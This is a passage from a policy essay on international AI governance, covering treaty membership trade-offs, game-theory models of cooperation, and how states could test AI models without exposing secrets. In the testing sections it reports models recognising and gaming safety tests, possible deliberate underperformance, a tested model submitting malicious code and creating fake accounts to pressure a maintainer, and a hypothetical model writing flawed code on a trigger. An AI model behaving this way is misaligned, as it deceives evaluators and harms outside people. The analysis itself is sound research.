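A developer can avoid a country's rules on sales by staying out of its market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the Chinese government learns little from its filing rules about the American models it has most reason to worry about. People in a market the developer avoids can still be harmed, because someone in another country could use the water-plant model against a European city where the developer has never sold anything.

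Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. The EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. China's rules for generative AI likewise exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public. SB 53 does better, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries.

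Even a regulator that receives a full report may be unable to pass it on. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states can exchange confidential information only with foreign regulators with whom they have a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 lets state officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. California could tell the federal government about an attack on a foreign hospital, but the federal government would then decide whether to tell the hospital's government.

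Supporters of national law could close this last gap with a much smaller treaty than the one they oppose. National regulators would still collect the reports and punish companies that hide information. The treaty would only require governments to share certain urgent warnings, with protection for trade secrets. Trump might not reject this duty as "globalist regulation", since he has already agreed to a channel for alerts with China. But using that channel is voluntary, and the treaty would make some warnings mandatory.

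## Does wider membership make commitments weaker?

All four views depend on a guess about what happens to an agreement when more states join. Supporters of a club expect the terms to get weaker, while supporters of universal membership think weaker terms can be avoided or are worth accepting. Political scientists call the problem the broader-deeper trade-off, and they have disagreed since the 1990s about how common it is.

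### Why consensus favours the least willing member

No state has to accept a treaty it dislikes. If a group works by consensus and every member takes on the same duty, the treaty can be no stronger than the least willing member will accept. Suppose five governments are negotiating a deadline for reporting AI incidents. The shortest deadlines that four of them would accept are 24 hours, 72 hours, 15 days and 30 days, and the fifth would accept no deadline. The five can agree only on a treaty without a deadline. If they leave out the most reluctant government, the other four can agree on 30 days. If they also leave out the next most reluctant, the remaining three can agree on 15 days. Governments also have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so one that could accept 30 days may pretend that it can't.

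The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution is often cited as an example of wider membership weakening commitments. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who say that the governments reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and that pollution then increased.

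A weaker text isn't always a worse agreement, however, because it may bind developers that a stricter one would miss.

### When inclusion is worth the weaker terms

Suppose an agreement's value is the share of the world's known AI computing power it covers, multiplied by its depth on a scale from 0 to 10. The United States has 75% of that computing power, China has 15% and everyone else has 10%.

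A club without China covers 85%. If its members accept duties of depth 8, it scores 0.85 × 8 = 6.8. If China joins and insists on depth 5 for everyone, the agreement covers 100% and scores 5. Admitting China therefore raises the score only if the wider group can agree on a depth above 6.8. In general, the depth after a state joins must exceed the depth without it multiplied by the share already covered.

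The score depends heavily on how coverage is measured. China produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025, so by that count a club without China covers only 67% and scores 5.4, not far above 5. The score depends even more on which state is missing. A club with China but without the United States covers 25% of the computing power and scores 2 at depth 8, so almost any agreement that the United States would sign is better. By this arithmetic, the case for softening the terms is much stronger when it would bring in the United States than when it would bring in China.

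But all of this assumes that danger falls in proportion to coverage, so that covering 85% of the computing power removes 85% of the danger. If a single uncovered developer can cause the whole harm, for instance by releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the world is only as safe as its least regulated frontier developer. The club without China then scores 0, because Chinese developers have no duties under it, and the universal agreement scores 5. In this case, admitting China raises the score as long as the resulting agreement has any depth above zero.

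The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that without rules, developers inside the club have a 10% chance of causing a global disaster each year, developers in China have the same chance, and each point of depth removes a tenth of the original risk. The club leaves a 2% risk from its members and a 10% risk from China, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 11.8%. The universal agreement is better because it leaves a 5% risk from each, or about 9.8% in total. If the unregulated risk from China were only 2%, the club would be better, with a total risk of about 4% compared with about 6% under the universal agreement.

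These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would gain time depends partly on the danger from outside the club staying low for a while. Anyone who thinks Chinese developers could soon build models as dangerous as those built inside the club should be willing to accept much weaker commitments to include them.

### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to be small

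Even if every state wanted strict rules, each might prefer to leave the burden to the others. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. The usual definition of a stable agreement adds that no outsider would do better by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace both conditions to research on price-fixing cartels.

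The standard result takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose there are *n* identical states, and each chooses how much effort to put into reducing a shared danger. Every state benefits from everyone's effort but pays only for its own:

payoff = *b* × (total effort) − *c* × (own effort)² / 2

An outsider considers only its own benefit, so it stops where an extra unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, at *b*/*c*. The members of a group of *k* states maximise their joint payoff. Each unit of effort now benefits *k* members, so each of them makes an effort of *kb*/*c*. In units of *b*²/*c*, the payoffs are:

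- for a member of a group of *k*: *n* − *k* + *k*²/2
- for an outsider when the group has *k* members: *n* − *k* + *k*² − 1/2

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a group of *k* − 1, whose remaining members reduce their effort a little. It is better off staying only if

*n* − *k* + *k*²/2 ≥ *n* − (*k* − 1) + (*k* − 1)² − 1/2

which simplifies to

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0

This holds only when *k* is between 1 and 3, so at most three members stay. The values of *b*, *c* and *n* have dropped out, and the answer is the same for ten states or two hundred. With ten states and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, the numbers are as follows:

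| Members | Total effort by all ten states | Payoff to a member | Its payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten states cooperated, each would get a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 if none did. But any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving and benefiting from the others' work. At three members, a state is indifferent between staying and leaving, so economists tend to describe the stable size as two or three. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox". He finds that ten identical countries that can form several groups settle into five pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

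In this model, adding members makes the commitments stronger, because each member takes more states' interests into account. Each state in a group of ten must do five times as much as each state in a group of two. The large group fails because its terms are so demanding that leaving is attractive. The talks over a reporting deadline have a different problem, since the reluctant state weakens the terms and then stays.

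### How well the model fits AI

The assumption that states are identical is the least realistic one for AI. The United States has most of the known computing power, while most countries have no frontier developer. Finus and McGinty (2015) allow costs and benefits to differ in any way and find that these differences can help cooperation, especially when states can compensate one another. A state that stands to gain a lot may do most of the work itself or pay others to help. Differences can also produce large agreements that achieve little. Grabisch and colleagues describe a study in which big groups were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. An AI treaty with a hundred members and no frontier developers would be in a similar position.

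The formula also adds states' efforts together, so extra work by one state makes up for neglect by another. This is reasonable for carbon emissions, but more testing in San Francisco doesn't make an untested model in Hangzhou safer. If everyone's protection depends on the lowest effort, a state that cuts its effort also reduces its own protection, so it gains much less from free-riding. States can then sustain any common standard that each would want if the others matched it. They still have to trust each other to keep to it, as do two rivals who would both rather hold back than win a race. Independent checks can make that trust easier.

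Competition gives countries a stronger reason to stay out than the formula suggests. A country that ignores a climate treaty gets cleaner air without cutting its own emissions, but a country that stays out of an AI treaty may also overtake members whose developers have slowed down. Disclosure duties put members at less of a competitive disadvantage than limits on training do, though a developer may still fear that a rival will learn from its reports.

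Members can also keep some benefits to themselves, such as testing methods, access to chips and warnings about dangerous models, whereas a better climate reaches everyone. Keeping these benefits from non-members makes leaving less attractive, and larger groups become stable if the benefits are valuable enough. In the example with ten states, five members would stay if membership brought each of them an extra 4, but keeping all ten would take an extra 31.5 each, more than three times what a state gets when nobody cooperates.

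Whether a state stays in an agreement also depends on how the other members would react if it left. In the table, they carry on without it. If they would instead abandon the agreement, a member of the group of ten would stay, because it gets 50 inside and would get only 9.5 after leaving. Grabisch and colleagues describe research on a middle case, in which a state thinks ahead to further departures. If one state leaves a group of five, the remaining four are not stable, so another leaves and three are left. The first state to leave ends up with 15.5, less than the 17.5 it had as a member, so a group of five can last if its members foresee this. An agreement between only the United States and China has the simplest form of this protection, because if either leaves, no agreement remains for it to free-ride on.

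Three is therefore not a natural limit for AI agreements. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the number of states that can sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to at least 200.

### Starting with the willing and admitting others in sequence

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded in 1998 that bodies which start small tend to end up with deeper commitments than those which start with many members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states choosing a single pollution limit. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest. If all eleven vote by simple majority, they adopt the limit that state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 take part, they adopt the stricter limit that state 3 prefers. Downs and colleagues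 recommend that a body stay fairly exclusive at first and admit other states as they become more willing to meet its standard.

Their own model requires a two-thirds majority, which can protect an early standard after reluctant states join. Suppose there are eleven states, numbered 1 to 11, and each prefers a limit equal to its number. There is no limit at the start, and members change the limit by one unit at a time. States 1 to 5 are the founders and need four votes to tighten the limit, so they stop at 4, because only three of them want to go lower. The other six states then join one by one. Loosening the limit to 5 would take eight of the eleven votes, but only seven states, 5 to 11, want this. If all eleven had started together, they would have needed eight votes to tighten the limit and would have stopped at 8, which is twice as loose under the same voting rule.

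Gilligan objects that voting is a poor model of treaty-making, because a state that loses a vote can refuse to sign or can cheat. In the example, state 11 would have to accept a limit far below the one it wants, and the voting rule gives it no reason to join. It might join to get something that only members receive. Otherwise, the founders keep their strict standard and the reluctant states stay out.

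The order of admission also works only if the founders stay willing. The United States was a founder of the Network, but its government has since turned against binding global rules. A voting rule that keeps newcomers from weakening the text can't prevent a founder from leaving. If that founder has 75% of the computing power, the strict standard would then cover at most a quarter of it.

### Different duties for different members

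Gilligan's main argument is that the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, adding a reluctant state gives the others no reason to do less.

In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a pollution level for each. Every state on the list must accept, or the bargaining continues with a new proposer. Members later punish any cheat by returning to their old pollution levels for a time. Gilligan works through an example with five states. Left alone, the first four would emit one unit each and the fifth would emit two. The first state makes the proposal:

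| | Treaty with all five states | Treaty without state 5 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the proposer) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| State 5 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

State 5 gets lenient terms but still cuts its pollution by a third. States 2, 3 and 4 value this enough to accept deeper cuts than they would in a treaty without state 5, so the broader agreement is also deeper for most of its members.

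The weak point of Gilligan's argument is the requirement that every invited state accept. State 5 would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, and it signs only because refusing would delay the whole agreement. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. In reality, the other four could go ahead without state 5, which would then have good reason to stay out.

In the calculation about China, if the other members keep their duties at depth 8 and China accepts depth 5, the agreement scores 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 5 = 7.55, which is higher than the club's 6.8. If we assume that the least regulated developer decides everything, the agreement scores 5, the same as a uniform agreement at depth 5. So if members can have different duties, admitting China is better than excluding it in both cases.

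Whether members can take on different commitments depends on the duty. China could report incidents within a week and the United States within a day, and nobody would gain much from the difference. Members could also start by allowing outsiders to test different kinds of models. But they would probably insist on the same ceiling on computing power used for training, because a state with a higher ceiling could overtake the others. Wider membership is therefore likely to weaken commitments on disclosure and testing less than it weakens limits on development. The Trump administration might still reject an unequal reporting duty on principle, because it worries about rules that constrain American companies more than Chinese ones.

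Nordhaus gives another reason to prefer a single standard, which is that separate terms for each country are unstable. Suppose three countries gain a total of 300 from an agreement and split it equally. If a majority can rewrite the terms, two of them can change the split to 110, 110 and 80, and a majority can overturn any other split the same way. Nordhaus thinks the Kyoto Protocol's country-by-country targets for greenhouse gases suffered from this instability. The danger would be smaller in an AI agreement that can't work without both the United States and China, since outvoting either one would wreck the deal.

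### Making it costly to stay out

Nordhaus proposes to solve the free-riding problem by penalising outsiders. Members of a climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries that stayed out.

The example with ten states helps show why this might work. Suppose the treaty fixes each state's effort at *e*, instead of letting members maximise their joint payoff, and that each state would make an effort of 1 without a treaty. A state that leaves while the others comply gains (*e* − 1)²/2. If the treaty requires an effort of 2, a penalty of just over 0.5 is enough to keep all ten states in. The penalty has to exceed 2 for an effort of 3, and 8 for an effort of 5. Because it rises with the square of the extra effort required, modest treaties are much easier to hold together than ambitious ones. A modest treaty with many members can also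 achieve more than a small club. Ten states that each make an effort of 2 produce a total of 20, compared with 16 when three states cooperate fully and seven stay out.

Nordhaus tested the proposal in an economic model with 15 regions, using four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25 a tonne, all or most regions joined even with a very low tariff. Coming close to the $50 target required a tariff of about 5%, and at $100 some regions stayed out even at 10%. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower global average carbon price than a $50 target because so few regions joined.

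One of these calculations assumes a $25 carbon price and a club that already includes all the other rich countries. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariffs, but would gain $44.1 billion if the club imposed a 4% tariff on outsiders. The tariff also benefits the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to exempt outsiders.

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus wants trade law changed to forbid retaliation. The United States and China have fought a trade war for years, so it is hard to imagine either holding back in a dispute over AI. A club of smaller states would find it even harder to put a tariff on the United States, because they need its models and chips. Restrictions on chips, which may seem a more natural incentive than tariffs, encourage China to join only if joining would end them.

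Real treaties give the general idea some support. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's later review of environmental treaties found very few that made countries do much more for a global good than they would have done alone, and the successful ones used outside penalties such as trade restrictions.

### What 211 environmental treaties show

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all of them open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, and financial or technical help. They estimated how each feature related to the number of countries that had ratified the treaty by 2006, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

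| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical obligations | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Help available to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

As the trade-off predicts, specific targets discouraged countries from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Help more than offset the effect of targets: in the model, a treaty with both numerical targets and help for all members attracts about 25% more ratifications than a treaty with neither. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members. Their main results also held separately for rich and poor countries, large and small ones,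 and democracies and autocracies.

There are several reasons not to apply this directly to AI. Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and they acknowledge they can't fully rule out that most of these clauses are little more than nominal. States have no reason to fear penalties that nobody will impose, so the finding about enforcement may show only that weak enforcement doesn't discourage them from joining.

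The sample also includes only treaties that governments finished negotiating. If they dropped a strict inspection clause because a major state threatened to walk out, the final treaty counts as one without inspections, and the data don't show how the clause would have affected membership. Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states from joining, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too. The very large figure for help to developing countries also calls for caution, since negotiators are most likely to offer such help when they already want nearly every country to join.

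The biggest problem for AI is that the analysis counts every ratification equally. The Kyoto Protocol had 109 in this dataset, far more than the 64 that the model predicted, but the United States was not among them. Weighting countries by their emissions might have made Kyoto's membership look much less broad. An AI treaty could likewise attract many developing countries by offering training and computing power, as WAICO hopes to do, but the United States and China don't need that kind of help, so the treaty might not cover any more frontier developers.

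A later study of the world trade system, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, finds only a few statistical comparisons of treaties with different memberships, including Bernauer and colleagues' work, and reports that they show little support for the trade-off. This fits Gilligan's argument. But comparing treaties can't show what happens inside one body as it grows, which is what matters for a club that plans to admit China later. The European Union is somewhat encouraging, since Gilligan notes that its members integrated further even as their number increased. But they also had a large common market to offer newcomers, and they could refuse applicants that did not accept their rules.

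### What would settle the question for AI

Testing institutes could gather some of the missing evidence now by recording when a dangerous ability, such as breaking into industrial control systems, first appears in a member country's model and when it first appears in an outsider's. If outsiders are usually two years behind, members have time to prepare, and how much computing power a club covers is a fair guide to its value. If the gap is only a few months, the least regulated developer matters most, and even a shallow duty on that developer is worth a lot. These dates are easier to establish for open-weight models than for unreleased ones.

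It would also help to know what the reluctant states would accept. Governments could draft one narrow duty, such as a 24-hour warning about escaped models, and offer it to the United States and China in two versions, one with the same deadline for both and one with different deadlines. If China rejected the version with the same deadline but accepted the other, that would support Gilligan's argument. If either country rejected both versions, the obstacle would be the duty itself, and a more flexible treaty would not remove it.

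The Network could try the same draft without China. The calculation in which a club scores higher gives it a depth of 8, but no club has come close to that for frontier models, and the Network has not announced any binding duty. If its members could agree only on depth 2, their agreement would score 1.7, while a universal agreement of the same depth would score 2. Leaving China out makes commitments stronger only if the remaining members, including the United States, agree to more than they would have with China taking part.

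## Can a state open its AI models to testing without giving away secrets?

A government may be willing to hold its developers to strict rules but still refuse to let foreigners check that it does. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states have made so few agreements to limit weapons mainly because of what inspections could reveal. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win an arms race or a war.

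### The inspector's dilemma

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another wants to stop it. A deal between them must allow enough monitoring to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal (the security requirement).

If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the transparency requirement is

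[*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)] × *L* ≥ *sG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs *k* to attempt, has a chance *s* of succeeding soon, and brings a gain *G* if it succeeds. The left-hand side is the deterrent. The cheat loses *L* if the deal collapses, which happens if the weapon appears or if monitors detect a failed attempt. They detect a failed attempt with probability *q*.

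Suppose *s* is 0.2, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *L* is 10. The temptation is then 7, and monitors need at least a 62.5% chance of detecting an attempt. If spies and satellites give only a 30% chance, the deal also needs inspectors. If the weapon is worth only 20, the temptation falls to 3 and the required chance falls to 12.5%, so the deal can rely on spies and satellites alone.

Inspectors can make cheating almost certain to be detected, so mistrust need not prevent a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, two states would always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. In their model, deals that need inspectors fail because inspectors can't avoid learning other things.

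In one of the main examples, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered arms that each side could monitor by itself.

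Fear of spying may not have been Iraq's only reason for keeping inspectors away, since it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Still, the same difficulty appears in three very different periods, which is a good reason to expect trouble over AI.

### How AI compares with weapons

Coe and Vaynman expect the dilemma to be worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to make, spread over many sites and hard to distinguish from civilian goods, and when other secrets are nearby. AI meets only some of these conditions. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same either way. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem states face in trying to curb military competition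 over a technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

A trained model is also much easier to steal than a warship or a missile. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a tester who copied the parameters could carry the whole model out on a portable drive.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections should be safer in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites. The United States is such a country, but its AI firms' research is among the things a rival would most like to see. China has the same problem, and because its government conceals more of its affairs, it also has the usual worries of a closed state.

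Unlike missiles, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

AI has one large advantage over weapons for inspection, because a computer program can examine a model and output a single fact about it. In principle, an inspector could then confirm a claim without seeing the secret behind it.

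### What each level of access reveals

"Access" to a model can mean anything from a customer account to months inside the company.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model behaves for customers and how well its refusals hold up | Little that a customer couldn't, though many answers together can help train an imitation |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The most dangerous things the model can do | Working attack methods; how far ahead the developer is |
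| Reasoning records | Whether the model plans to deceive or recognises a test | Worked examples, which are better training material than bare answers |
| Further training of the model | Whether a little training brings out abilities that the model did not show | How easily the model adapts to new tasks; possibly a version with new dangerous skills |
| Parameters | Almost anything about the model itself, including its internal activity, without the developer watching | The complete model, ready to run |
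| Internal documents and staff | What the developer knew, how it trained the model and whether it has stronger ones | Training methods, plans and bottlenecks |

Even the first row carries some risk. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If customers can extract capabilities through an ordinary interface, a tester who sees the model's reasoning records and faces no refusals could do it faster.

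Internal documents, which may describe training methods, can be more sensitive than a model's parameters. A stolen model loses much of its value once a better one comes out, usually within a year, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. So a developer might reasonably hand over an old model but refuse to discuss how it trains new ones.

One compromise is for the tester to send its programs to the developer's own machines and receive only the results, so the developer never hands over the model's parameters. The tester then has to trust that the developer loaded the right model and didn't alter the results, which is acceptable between friendly states but not between rivals.

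Testing with the safeguards off can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a live internet connection and its cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed behaviour that might never have appeared in tests through an ordinary customer account, but it involved an outsider who hadn't agreed to take part.

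Thieves also target the testers. METR (2026), the American evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An international testing body that held several countries' secrets would be a far more attractive target.

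### What the Network has tested together

The Network's members have completed three joint tests, all intended mainly to improve testing methods. The first, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already published as an open-weight model.

The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. A developer that checks refusals only in English could easily miss the differences between languages.

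The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The testers used both open and closed models and focused on methodological problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how dangerous any model is.

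These exercises show that institutes from very different countries can run the same tests and learn from one another. They are weak evidence that states can protect their secrets during testing, because an open-weight model has few secrets left to protect and none of the exercises required a member to open an unreleased model to all the others. The United States, which has the most to protect, also seems to have become less involved. UK AISI's list of participants in the third test includes every member except the United States, and the American institute is also missing from the list for the second test.

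### What developers let governments test

Developers have given more access to governments they deal with directly. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Two governments can therefore share access to an unreleased model, at least when they are close allies.

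*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for American government review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them. The government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government can't tell from such a process what officials tested, how thoroughly they tested it or what they found.

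On 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. The plan centres on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

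An auditor could see much more than a customer does and, unlike a foreign institute, would not work for a government that wants the company's secrets. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, and Beijing would have no more reason to believe an American firm's auditor than the firm itself.

The American testing centre is also unlikely to reassure Beijing. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If China opened a model to CAISSI, it would have to assume that the White House could see the results.

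### Testing Chinese models without permission

In July 2026, the American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete, working attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

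The testers didn't need Moonshot's agreement. They also had deeper access to Kimi K3 than most testers get to American models, because anyone with the parameters can remove refusals, train the model further or examine its internal activity.

But the score doesn't measure Moonshot's unreleased models. ExploitBench also starts from a flaw that someone has already found, so a low score doesn't show that the model is poor at finding new ones. The model might have deliberately underperformed if it recognised the test, and better tools or instructions might have raised the score.

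The House committee also warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a model could write safe code for most users but introduce a flaw when a request mentions a particular company. The committee wants to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, which is a reason to check its more specific claims, but its general point is sound because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, even when they have the model's parameters.

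China can learn much less about the best American models this way, because their developers keep the parameters private. A treaty that gave both countries equal access would therefore require the United States to reveal more, since it would open closed models in return for access to some it can already download. American negotiators would probably want something extra, such as access to Chinese developers' unreleased models or internal incident reports.

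### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A company may hesitate to reveal its evidence even to the public in its own country. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

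METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

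Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would learn a lot from a list of the bottlenecks in a leading company's research. But the same evidence would help the public judge whether AI development is accelerating dangerously. METR is an American non-profit, and Anthropic had invited it in. A Chinese inspector asking for the same documents would worry Anthropic much more, and the US government would probably object too.

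On the other hand, Anthropic withheld the evidence from the public but let METR check it, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The subject was also unusually sensitive. An inspector who wants to know whether a model can break into a water-treatment plant may not need to know how the company trained it.

The assessment also shows how much a company controls when access is voluntary. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right of access would remove some of that pressure.

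### Public reports and confidential ones

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their accounts of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version describes the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gives a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

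The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

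METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring data that outsiders couldn't see, although METR had seen some of them through other work.

Anyone can criticize a public report, including people the company would never have invited to review it, but the report contains only what the company is willing to show its competitors. A confidential report can contain almost everything, but readers then have to rely on the honesty and skill of a few evaluators. For a warning about software flaws, a confidential report is clearly better. For a claim such as "our models are not yet dangerous", publishing a version with the main numbers would be worth some loss of secrecy.

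An arrangement METR already uses could make confidential reports more credible. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' reasoning records and to non-public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they could not edit its conclusions. In the later Anthropic assessment, METR could also disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

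Governments could use the same rules in a treaty. An evaluator could tell every member, "We found a severe danger, and the state has withheld the details." That would reveal very little, and the other members would at least know what to ask about. The hard part is finding an evaluator that both Washington and Beijing trust. A team from both countries might work, provided that neither side could block a finding.

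### From declarations to inspections

To find out whether a state is hiding a model, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are doing.

The simplest method is for each state to declare its large data centres, chips and training runs. This takes little effort, but a state can lie. Even so, a declaration gives inspectors specific claims to disprove, and a government that has signed a false one can't later claim it misunderstood what was required.

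Chip accounting checks the list against other records. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can start with the number made and subtract those they can account for. If factories have made a million chips, 20,000 have broken down and states have declared 970,000, then 10,000 are missing.

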